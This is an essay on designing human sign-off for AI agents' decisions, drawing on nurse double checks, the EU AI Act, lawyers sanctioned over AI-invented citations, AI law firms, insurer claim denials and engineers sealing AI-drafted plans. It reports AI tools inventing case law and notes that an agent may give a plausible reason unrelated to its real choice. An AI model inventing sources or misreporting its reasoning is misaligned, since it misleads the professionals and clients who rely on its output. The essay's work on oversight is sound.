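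Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, but the evidence that this prevents errors is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

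The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies were scarce, but defended the judicious use of independent double checks. This was fair, since a lack of good studies does not show that the checks are useless.

Westbrook (2026), one of the review's authors, has since gone further, arguing in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory and let nurses decide when they need one. Her team observed more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital whose policy required independent double checks for nearly 70% of them. Nurses checked independently in about 1% of cases. In 93% of the checks they shared information, for example by naming the drug that the second nurse was about to check. The team found no link between the double checks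 and fewer or less serious errors. This is strong evidence against double checks as nurses actually do them, but too few were independent to show much about whether independent checks work.

Westbrook's team then ran a simulation in which nurses checked medicines alone or in independent pairs, with errors planted among the doses. Pairs found 77.7% of the planted errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses working alone, so independent double checks helped on average. Westbrook stresses, however, that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than alone, and attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task.

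The pairs still did much worse than the simple theory predicts. If nurses working alone miss 33.7% of errors, two independent nurses should both miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%, which matches the formula at a correlation of about 0.5. Reduced effort, as well as shared blind spots, must explain some of that shortfall.

The benefit also depended on experience. Experienced nurses found 82.5% of the errors when working in pairs and 63.2% when working alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 67% in pairs and 73% alone, but this difference was small enough to be chance. If the difference was real, these nurses must have checked less carefully when they knew someone else was checking too. Correlated errors couldn't explain it, because two people who always miss the same errors would still find as many together as either would alone.

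Double checks also take time, about six to nine minutes each by Westbrook's estimate. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors, length of stay or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. Deaths from medication errors are rare, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip these checks and how hospitals can improve compliance. The common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check was unnecessary. They also note that it can be unclear which of the two nurses is responsible, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. They recommend that hospitals define independent checking and require it mainly in higher-risk situations.

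### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to its list of banned fans, the stadium may not turn the visitor away unless both reviewers confirm the match. One objection blocks action, so nobody has to resolve a disagreement between the reviewers. This reduces the risk of turning away the wrong person but lets in some people who really are on the list.

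Article 14(5) does not define "separately". The stadium could meet the rule's purpose by having each person compare the two faces before learning what the other decided. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows one of them to be the system's operator, who would find it harder to judge independently after already reacting to the system's alert.

The European Commission's text allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum only if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so broad use of the exception would remove the second check where people need it most.

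The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties also covers this rule. The date for biometric systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### The tenant's hardship claim

Requiring reviewers to agree suits the hardship claim because a tenant who is wrongly refused could eventually lose their home, and judging the claim doesn't require a professional licence. The association could have two clerks check every proposed refusal and hold it if either objects. If the agent proposes granting relief, one clerk is probably enough, since a mistake would cost the association money but wouldn't harm the tenant.

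Suppose the agent proposes 200 refusals a year and 20 are wrong. A single clerk who misses 20% of errors would let 4 through. Two such clerks, whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, would let through about 2.4. They would hold about 31 refusals, of which about 18 would be real errors, so whoever reviews the held claims has good reason to take them seriously.

Reviewers easily lose their independence when they check the same evidence in the same way. In claim 2207, the agent counted a $1,650 transfer from the tenant's savings as income. Two clerks who each add up the deposits without checking their sources will make the same mistake, and the file will then contain three matching but incorrect figures. It would be safer for one clerk to work from the bank statements while the other works from payslips and benefit letters, or phones the tenant.

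Each clerk should answer before seeing the other's answer or the agent's. The association can enforce this more easily than a hospital can, because its software can hide the first answer and hold the letter until the second arrives, while nurses at a bedside can hardly avoid hearing each other.

Another vote on the same file is a poor way to settle a disagreement between the clerks. If they disagree about a fact, such as where the 1,650 dollars came from, someone should ask the tenant. If they disagree about whether a savings transfer counts as income, the manager responsible for the policy should decide, then apply the answer to every claim, including those the association has already refused.

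Clerks who sit in the same office can still copy each other. Matching wrong answers are better evidence of copying than matching correct ones, since careful clerks ought to agree on the correct answer. The evidence is stronger if both clerks enter the same unusual wrong figure on a known-answer item. Copying isn't the only possible cause, so the association should ask the clerks how they reached the figure before accusing anyone.

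Deference to seniority is a problem mainly when a junior clerk knows what a senior one has decided. The software can hide names and job titles. If the two have to discuss a disagreement, the junior clerk should speak first, and the record should keep both original answers so that any change of mind is visible.

Stopping each clerk from relying on the other is harder. The association can score them individually on known-answer items, so that a clerk who leaves the work to a colleague gets a low score even when the pair does well. It could also mix the refusals with other claims that only one clerk will check, without telling the clerks which are which. A clerk who can't tell whether anyone else will look at a claim has less reason to skim it. The idea is untested, but it fits the simulation, in which individual nurses caught more errors when checking alone.

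## Getting sign-off from a registered professional

Five clerks could agree that the housing association should sue a tenant for 3,200 dollars of unpaid rent without any of them knowing whether the association gave the tenant enough notice. The claim therefore needs sign-off from a registered professional, in this case a lawyer, who can be disciplined for approving it carelessly. Even so, recent court cases show that some lawyers sign documents without checking their contents.

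Sometimes the law requires the deployer to use a professional. For example, US federal courts and most state courts don't let an organisation bring a claim without a lawyer, although some small claims courts make an exception.

### Choosing and instructing the professional

Before its agent sends a decision for sign-off, the deployer should do five things:

1. Find the profession and the jurisdiction. These depend on the decision and where it takes effect, not on where the deployer has its office. If the tenant lives in Ohio, the association needs a lawyer who may practise in Ohio's courts, even if its usual lawyer works in Pennsylvania.
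2. Find the person on the official register. In the United States, a state's bar or highest court keeps the list of its lawyers. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) keeps the list of solicitors. The deployer should search the register itself, match the name and number, and look for suspensions or restrictions. Calling the person on the number in the register helps to rule out an impostor. The deployer should repeat the search before each sign-off, because a lawyer in good standing in March may be suspended by June.
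3. Check competence and insurance. A register establishes that someone may practise, but often reveals little about what they are good at. A trademark lawyer may be perfectly entitled to file a rent claim and never have seen one. The association should ask how many such claims the lawyer handled last year. It should also ask for proof of insurance, which most US states don't require lawyers to carry.
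4. Agree in writing what the professional will certify. "Approved" could mean that the sum is right, that the notice was valid, or that suing is a good idea.
5. Record what the professional examined, what they accepted from someone else, and which version of the document they approved.

For the arrears claim, the lawyer's record might read: "I read the lease, the notice and the draft claim, and opened each authority it cites. I took the balance from the association's ledger and did not compare it with the bank records." The association would then know that nobody has verified the balance.

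### What a signature asserts

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, requires a lawyer to sign every document that a represented party files. By presenting the document, the lawyer makes several assertions "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief" (quoted in Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). The lawyer asserts that the document has no improper purpose, such as harassment, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence or are likely to have it after further investigation, and that any denials are reasonable.

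Under *Rule 11*, the lawyer must first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. The rule therefore requires an honest belief based on some work, and a lawyer can comply and still be wrong. It doesn't require a sworn statement of the document's facts unless another law does.

Before 1993, a signature under the rule also certified that the signer "has read the pleading, motion, or other paper" (US Supreme Court, *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.*, 1991). The current text omits those words, but courts haven't taken this as permission to sign unread work. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on and confirm that they exist.

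A rent claim would normally go to a state court, and most states have a similar rule. Some of these rules are becoming more specific about citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national organisation of US lawyers, addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is guidance on professional ethics, not law. It holds lawyers responsible for work they produce with generative AI (GAI) but sets no fixed amount of checking. The amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer using AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested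 the tool on some of them and found its summaries accurate.

This seems reasonable for summaries that only the lawyer will use. It is a poor model for court citations, because opening a cited case takes only a few minutes and one invented case can do serious damage.

A doctor who signs a prescription makes a different sort of assertion, that the medicine is suitable for this patient, not that it will work. The General Medical Council, which keeps the UK's register of doctors, holds them responsible for every prescription they sign and expects them to know enough about the patient's health before they prescribe. If an agent drafts a repeat prescription, the doctor who signs it needs to know the patient's other medicines and recent test results, which a correct copy of last year's prescription won't show.

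An auditor who signs a report on a company's accounts gives an opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In the UK, a named individual signs on behalf of the audit firm. The signer hasn't looked at every invoice, and junior staff will have tested most of the samples, but the signer is responsible for having directed and reviewed enough work to support the opinion. Of the three professions, auditing is the closest match for a deployer whose agent makes thousands of decisions, because auditors have always had to give opinions on far more transactions than they could read.

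### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

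Part of the decline may reflect delays in recording cases. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill, so it gained 150 in the next six weeks. At most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, which means Charlotin added at least 33 older decisions late. The third-quarter figure could therefore still rise.

The total also covers more than lawyers whom courts have punished. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, even if it only gave a warning. He doesn't try to count false citations that no court discussed. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. Among the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of 3,000 dollars. More than half recorded neither. Disciplinary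 bodies may act later, but the threat to a lawyer's livelihood seems weaker than a deployer might assume.

Some penalties are severe. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years (Legal Cheek, *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases*, 2026). Her submissions cited nonexistent cases, made-up paragraphs from real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her argument. By late October, the British barrister Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

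In one American case, a lawyer's failure to check his work harmed his client. The toy company Flycatcher had sued several online sellers, including Affable Avenue, for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court to dismiss the claim. A lawyer for another defendant noticed that many of the cases cited in Feldman's brief didn't exist and gave him a list. Feldman replied that he had lost access to the databases he needed to verify them, and then asked the other lawyer to check his new draft.

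The court ordered Feldman to explain himself. His explanation contained a false quotation, and a later brief cited another case that didn't exist, although he and the other parties had already cited the correct one several times. He said the mistake happened during a final check of the citations. In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla struck out Affable's submissions and entered a default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a decision on its defence.

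The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) adds that 14 of the 60 cases in the first brief were invented. Feldman had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Failla did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing, but she held that even if Feldman's account was true, he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. In October 2026 she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors.

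That payment does not help Affable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit against Feldman. Such a suit could take years and may recover little if the lawyer is uninsured, so a deployer should ask about insurance before the lawyer signs anything.

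Feldman's conduct was extreme, and few lawyers would carry on after a judge's warning. But because Failla was acting on her own initiative, she had to find bad faith, not just carelessness, before she could punish him. A lawyer who makes an honest mistake may face no penalty. According to Charlotin's entry on *Gharavi v. Google*, a federal court in California declined in January 2026 to sanction a lawyer over a non-existent case that came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. That seems fair to the lawyer, but it wouldn't help a client who relied on the citation.

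Adding more signatures doesn't necessarily prevent errors. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a December 2025 case in which an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over a brief with invented material. The partner who drafted the text with ChatGPT knew that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer, who reviewed it last, told the court that he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. Each could assume that someone else would check the citations, much like the nurses who checked less carefully in pairs. The lead lawyer also argued that only one of the brief's 58 cases was false, but the other side found 14 places where the cited cases didn't support the brief's claims.

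A written scope of review would have exposed that gap before the court did. If the drafter and the lead lawyer had each recorded "citations not checked", anyone comparing their records would have seen the problem.

Errors found in review also have to be corrected properly. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk spotted false quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course.

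### Garfield.Law

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, which is close to the association's arrears claim. A business uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is still in time and whether the debtor is solvent, drafts letters, and can prepare the case through to trial.

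The SRA required several safeguards. The client has to approve every step. Garfield can't propose case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Like all regulated law firms, the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance.

The client's approval is permission more than verification. A plumber can confirm that a customer owes £900 but probably can't tell whether the letter follows the court's rules, so the solicitors have to check that. At launch, founder Philip Young, a commercial litigator, told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he was tracking live claims and "watching all the documents that have been generated". Once he was confident in the results, he planned to move to "risk-based sampling", in which solicitors would read only some documents,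 chosen by risk.

Garfield charged £7.50 for a letter that threatens court action. If a solicitor's time cost £120 an hour, five minutes of reading would cost £10, which is more than the fee, so a firm couldn't have a solicitor read every letter at that price for long.

As with the refunds, reviewing a random sample of documents can show whether the system works but does little for an individual client. Choosing documents by risk should help clients more, if the firm knows which ones are risky. Disputed claims and counterclaims would be an obvious start.

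Garfield has since won a trial for a freelance consultant who paid it about £400. On 14 May 2026 a London court awarded her £7,000 in unpaid fees and dismissed a counterclaim against her, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Dominic Li, the human barrister who presented the case, told Legal Cheek in *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) that the AI's documents were "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". Legal Cheek also reports that no lawyer handled the work before the trial. If that is right, the solicitors were responsible for a contested case that they had not worked on.

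By then Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims. The law firm Slaughter and May says Garfield has "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, a broader category than money recovered. Law firms also use Garfield, and 60% of those firms were chasing their own unpaid bills, Young told Legal Futures (*Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*). In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI-based firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration questions, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026).

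None of this shows how often Garfield's documents are wrong. One win is good evidence that the system can prepare a case to an acceptable standard, but a firm naturally publicises the cases it wins. The share of Garfield's claims that courts reject for paperwork errors would be more informative.

Garfield's solicitors and Feldman may both have taken responsibility for work they hadn't read, but Garfield's arrangement has a regulator's approval, while Feldman's ended in a default judgment. The main difference is what they did beforehand. Garfield limited the task to one type of claim, excluded case law, and had a solicitor read the early output before relaxing the checks. Feldman used general tools for open-ended legal research, where they are known to invent cases, and had been told about his errors. A US lawyer who copied Garfield's sampling would still have to persuade a judge that reading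 a sample of claims was a reasonable inquiry into the rest.

### Health insurance denials

Some US states let software approve a request for treatment but require a clinician to make any decision to refuse it on medical grounds. As with the hardship claims, refusals get the stricter check because a wrong refusal does more harm, in this case by leaving a patient without treatment.

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to judge the specific clinical issue may make that decision. The competence requirement matters because a licensed eye surgeon may know very little about chemotherapy.

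Three state laws from 2025 place different limits on health insurers' use of AI to refuse coverage. Texas prohibits using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Nebraska prohibits only refusals based solely on AI, which leaves room for a doctor to quickly approve the software's answer. Arizona comes closest to regulating the review itself, by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State laws like these generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, so they exclude many Americans with health cover through work.

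Requiring a doctor's sign-off does not guarantee that the doctor will look at the case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to check claims against a list of which tests and treatments matched which diagnoses. The system passed mismatched claims to company doctors, who could refuse them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

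Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as simple code-matching software, not AI, and said it sped up payment for common, cheap procedures. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That is a fair answer to the claim that patients went untreated, but a patient might still receive the bill. And if the software only matched codes, that is more reason to ask what medical judgment the doctors contributed.

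Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a case if true, so the ruling didn't establish how the doctors had made their decisions.

The newer laws would make a PXDX-style process harder to defend, especially in Arizona. But none of the four sets a minimum review time or lists the records a doctor must open, so a regulator would still have to prove that a review was too superficial. The laws also don't address how automatic approvals could affect doctors' judgment. If software approves every easy case, doctors see only the cases it has marked for refusal, and after a few hundred they may start to treat refusal as normal.

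### Professionals on demand

A deployer without its own lawyer or doctor can let an agent contact one through an online service. Pearl (2025) connects agents to "lawyers, doctors, mechanics, and more" through MCP, the standard that Tendem also uses. It suggests that agents call an expert when their confidence is low, when the question concerns a regulated field such as law or medicine, or when a user asks for a human.

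The agent can choose among three tools. The first returns an answer from Pearl's own AI, the second uses AI to collect the details before passing them to an expert, and the third goes straight to an expert. The first tool gives a fluent answer that no professional has checked, so the deployer should block it for anything that needs sign-off.

Pearl calls its experts "credentialed", but that doesn't mean they are currently on the right register. The association would need the lawyer's name and registration number to check that the lawyer may practise in the tenant's state. If the service won't provide them, the association hasn't bought sign-off from a registered professional, however qualified the expert is.

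A professional owes much more to a client than to a stranger who asks a question, including confidentiality and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. Online services often try to avoid creating a professional-client relationship through their terms. JustAnswer, an older question-and-answer service from Pearl's founder, has long carried a notice that its experts' answers are general information and aren't intended to create one. A deployer should assume the same of answers it buys through an agent unless the contract provides otherwise.

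A notice like this doesn't fully protect the expert. In the United States, a lawyer can take on duties to someone by giving specific advice that the person reasonably relies on, even without a formal agreement. Professional bodies can also discipline their members regardless of a website's terms. But a deployer that has accepted a notice that the answer is only general information will struggle to argue that it was reasonable to rely on that answer when filing a lawsuit. Although the expert may be liable, the deployer therefore has little chance of recovering anything.

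The association can avoid most of this uncertainty if one of its managers signs an agreement directly with a lawyer. The agreement would name the association as the client, define the type of claim, and specify what the lawyer will examine each time. The agent could then send each claim to that lawyer through any software. If no lawyer on the service will sign such an agreement, the association is buying an informed opinion from a stranger, which is closer to a screened check than to professional sign-off.

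### The claim for arrears

Suppose the agent proposes to sue the tenant from claim 2207 for 3,200 dollars. It sends the lawyer a draft claim and a summary: "Four months' rent unpaid, notice served, hardship relief refused." The lawyer could read both in two minutes and truthfully say that the claim is sound if those facts are right, but that would be a legal opinion on facts nobody has verified. To vouch for the claim itself, the lawyer would have to check the evidence for each part of the summary.

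| Statement in the draft claim | What the lawyer should examine | What the lawyer might find |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant owes 3,200 dollars | The lease, the rent ledger and the bank records for the same months | The total includes 100 dollars in late fees that the lease doesn't allow |
| The association gave proper notice | The notice, proof of when it arrived, and the local rule on how long it must be | The notice arrived two days late |
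| The law supports the claim | Every statute and case that the claim cites | One of the cases concerns commercial leases |
| The tenant isn't entitled to relief | The hardship claim and the reasons for refusing it | The agent counted a transfer from savings as income |

The lawyer doesn't have to do all of this alone. A screened clerk can compare the ledger with the bank records for a few dollars, and would probably do it more accurately than the lawyer, since the association has tested the clerk on that task. The lawyer can then concentrate on the notice, the citations and the refusal of relief. The record should name the clerk and list the figures the lawyer accepted from the clerk, so that no part of the claim goes unchecked because everyone assumed someone else had checked it.

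If the lawyer signs on those terms, the association has a professional opinion on a defined question from a named person who was entitled to practise on that day. A court or regulator can punish the lawyer for giving that opinion dishonestly or, in some cases, carelessly. How the lawyer and the association would share liability for a mistake is a separate question. The signature doesn't guarantee that the claim is correct or show how often similar claims are wrong.

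The association could get such a figure by occasionally sending the lawyer a claim with a planted fault, such as a notice period that is too short. The lawyer should agree to this in advance. The software must also prevent anyone from filing the planted claim. Otherwise, if the lawyer missed the fault, the association would be suing a tenant on a claim it knew to be false.

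## Getting work sealed by a licensed professional

The housing association's lawyer may sign a court claim that someone else drafted, as long as the lawyer makes a reasonable inquiry first. An engineer often has less freedom, because many US rules on seals depend on how much control the engineer had while the work was being done. If the association's agent finishes the plans for removing an interior wall and then looks for an engineer to seal them, the law may forbid the engineer to do so, even if the plans are sound.

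### What a seal adds to a signature

A seal is a stamp, embossed mark or computer image that typically shows a professional's name and licence number. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards for those professions, writes model laws that states can copy. A committee report in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) proposes clearer definitions of "signature" and "seal". It defines a signature as a name, mark or writing that a professional makes to verify or authenticate a document. A seal also represents that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document", which is a claim about how they did the work.

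NCEES scheduled a vote on these definitions for August 2026. A vote in favour would only send them to the committee that drafts the model law, and each state would still have to adopt them.

A document often needs both a seal and a signature. Since 17 July 2026, an engineer in Nebraska who applies a seal has had to write their signature and the date across or beside it, according to the Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *E&A Act Updated; Effective July 17, 2026*.

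States also specify which documents need a seal. Under Utah Code's *Practice Standards*, final plans, specifications and reports for a building need one, with some exceptions. Engineers must also seal their own final plans when they give them to a client, file them with a public authority or apply for a building permit, even for work that an unlicensed person could legally do. So in Utah, the agent's early sketches of the new opening wouldn't need a seal, but the engineer's final plans would.

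### Responsible charge

Engineers may normally seal only work over which they had responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* quotes this definition, under which reviewing documents after they are prepared is not enough if the engineer had no part in the design.

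NSPE doesn't regulate engineers, so its definition has no legal force by itself. But some licensing boards have similar rules that are binding. North Carolina bars engineers from sealing any document unless they were in responsible charge of the work, and its rules describe an engineer who can change or reject the work throughout its development.

Suppose the agent decides that a steel beam can replace the wall, chooses the beam's size and draws the posts that will support it. An engineer who first sees the finished drawing did not make those decisions or direct anyone who did. The engineer could recheck every figure and still not meet NSPE's definition.

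The association may still be able to use the drawing. Clients have long brought sketches to engineers, and an engineer could probably treat the agent's drawing the same way. But the engineer would then have to make the design decisions from scratch, which costs much more than a seal.

### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes advisory opinions on professional conduct, applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired, so Engineer A used AI for both jobs.

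For the report, Engineer A gave the software the client's information and refined the prompts. The engineer then checked key facts against journal articles and searched for phrases the software might have copied. Engineer A sealed the report and sent it to the client marked as a draft.

Engineer A prepared the plans with a drafting tool that was new to the market and that the engineer had never used. Engineer A gave the result a cursory review and adjusted some details to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions and the absence of safety features required by local regulations.

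The board accepted Engineer A's review of the report because the engineer knew the subject and checked the document thoroughly enough to keep it under their direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. But it found the work partly unethical because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out necessary technical citations. The board treated uploading the information to open-source AI software as making it public. This is too sweeping, since an engineer can run open-source software on their own computer without sending the data anywhere, though asking the client first is still a sensible duty.

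The board saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI to draft the plans. It faulted Engineer A for failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans. The board again compared the software to an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it.

The board reasoned that Engineer A should have disclosed the use of AI because it had shaped both documents so much, yet concluded that an engineer has no ethical duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it. A deployer who wants to know whether an engineer used AI should require disclosure in the contract.

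Engineer A began both documents by choosing the information and giving it to the software, so the main difference was how carefully the engineer checked the results. The case is therefore more useful to an engineer who works with an AI tool than to a client whose agent has finished a design before any engineer is involved.

An older opinion, Case 98-3, is closer to the client's position. It concerned a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. The board considered it unethical for an engineer to use the disc to offer design services without experience in the field. An AI agent can do far more than that CD-ROM, but an engineer who doesn't understand the field is no better at spotting the agent's mistakes than the disc's.

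### How the rules on AI differ

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) says in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* that engineers who use AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They must also supervise the work in progress, give the software only data they have verified, and keep records of the inputs, outputs and checks.

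Reproducing the output can't sensibly mean drawing the same plan line for line, since an AI model might not manage that twice itself. It probably means reaching the same engineering result by ordinary methods. For example, if the wall carries a strip of floor 12 feet wide, and the floor and everything on it weigh 55 pounds per square foot, the new beam has to carry 660 pounds per foot of its length. For a beam that rests on a post at each end, the greatest bending force is

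load per foot × span² ÷ 8

With a 12-foot span, this is 660 × 144 ÷ 8 = 11,880 foot-pounds. A real design would also need to account for the beam's own weight, how far it sags, and whether the posts and foundations can take the load, but any structural engineer could do this calculation by hand.

The engineer could also reproduce the agent's answer exactly and still be wrong. If a wall upstairs stands directly on this one and carries another floor of the same weight, the load and the bending force both double, to 1,320 pounds per foot and 23,760 foot-pounds. The engineer could discover this by looking upstairs, but not by repeating the calculation with the agent's inputs, so North Carolina's requirement to verify the data is at least as important as the requirement to be able to reproduce the output.

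NCEES Position Statement 6.10, adopted in 2025, takes a broader approach. Engineers must independently check AI outputs before using them, and should document the methods, data and assumptions behind them. The statement does not define "independent". A check that reused the agent's load of 660 pounds per foot would hardly qualify, so the engineer should at least get the inputs from another source.

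The statement is not law, but it encourages state boards to write their own rules. The Idaho board sent it to licensees in January 2026 and explained in an accompanying letter that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026)). None of the motions NCEES listed for its August 2026 meeting would change the statement.

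Utah's law seems to be the most permissive about sealing work that an agent has already finished. An engineer there may seal plans prepared by "a person exempt from licensure" after thoroughly reviewing them against the law and professional standards and making any necessary corrections. The clause does not require the engineer to have taken part in the design. Utah Code allows land surveyors to seal only work that they prepared or that someone prepared under a surveyor's supervision.

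An AI agent probably doesn't count as an exempt person. A Utah law from 2024 stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and an exemption from licensing makes sense only for someone who would otherwise need a licence. The association might argue that it prepared the plans itself, using the agent as a tool, but it would then have to show that an exemption covered its own work on that building. The clause doesn't mention AI, and it predates the legislature's 2025 amendment of the section, since FindLaw's copy from January 2025 already contains it.

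No court or licensing board appears to have ruled on this question, so an engineer who relied on the clause would risk their licence. It would be safer for the engineer to prepare the plans personally, using the agent as a tool, or to supervise an employee who uses it. Both options require the engineer to be involved before the design is finished.

The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) takes a similar position for architects. In a statement reproduced in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024), NCARB opposes limits on useful technology but says any new rule on AI must keep the architect in "responsible control" and accountable for every technical document under their seal. It defines responsible control as having final authority over the design, and the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate and integrate its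 technical decisions.

NCARB's model *Rules of Conduct* make it harder to seal an agent's work after a late review than this definition might suggest, since the definition emphasises authority and knowledge more than continuous involvement. Under the rules, architects may seal work that they prepared or that others prepared under their responsible control. They may also seal some work by another registered architect after reviewing it, but an agent can't be a registered architect.

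These differences may persist. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, tells investigators to expect inconsistent guidance. She wants them to ask whether the engineer chose the right AI tool, used it properly, oversaw it and accepted full responsibility, not just whether the engineer used AI. She also suggests starting with administrative tasks, such as scheduling and summaries, before using AI for work that needs a seal. This advice suits firms new to AI, but it doesn't help an engineer decide how closely to check an AI-generated calculation. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to create a model policy on generative AI for licensed professionals (Woolston, 2026, *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*).

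### The case for reviewing a finished design

There is a reasonable argument for letting an engineer seal a finished design after a thorough review. Someone who didn't make the design has less reason to defend it and may notice a mistake its author has stopped seeing. New York and Utah already accept late review in some situations. When an engineer became involved is also a crude measure of how well they understand the design, because one who visits the building and redoes every calculation may know it better than one who attended weekly meetings about it.

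But the boards have good reasons to refuse. A finished drawing shows a beam but not the assumption that nothing upstairs rests on it. Missing items are especially hard to notice, as Engineer A found with the safety features. A human designer can explain why they rejected another option, whereas an agent may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. An agent also has no licence to lose, so if it makes every decision, the licensing board can't discipline the decision-maker.

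Paying engineers per seal makes the problem worse. An engineer who charges 300 dollars for each seal and earns nothing for a refusal loses 300 dollars by refusing to seal faulty plans. The association can fix this by paying for the engineer's time whether or not they seal the plans, but a board can't be sure that every client will do so.

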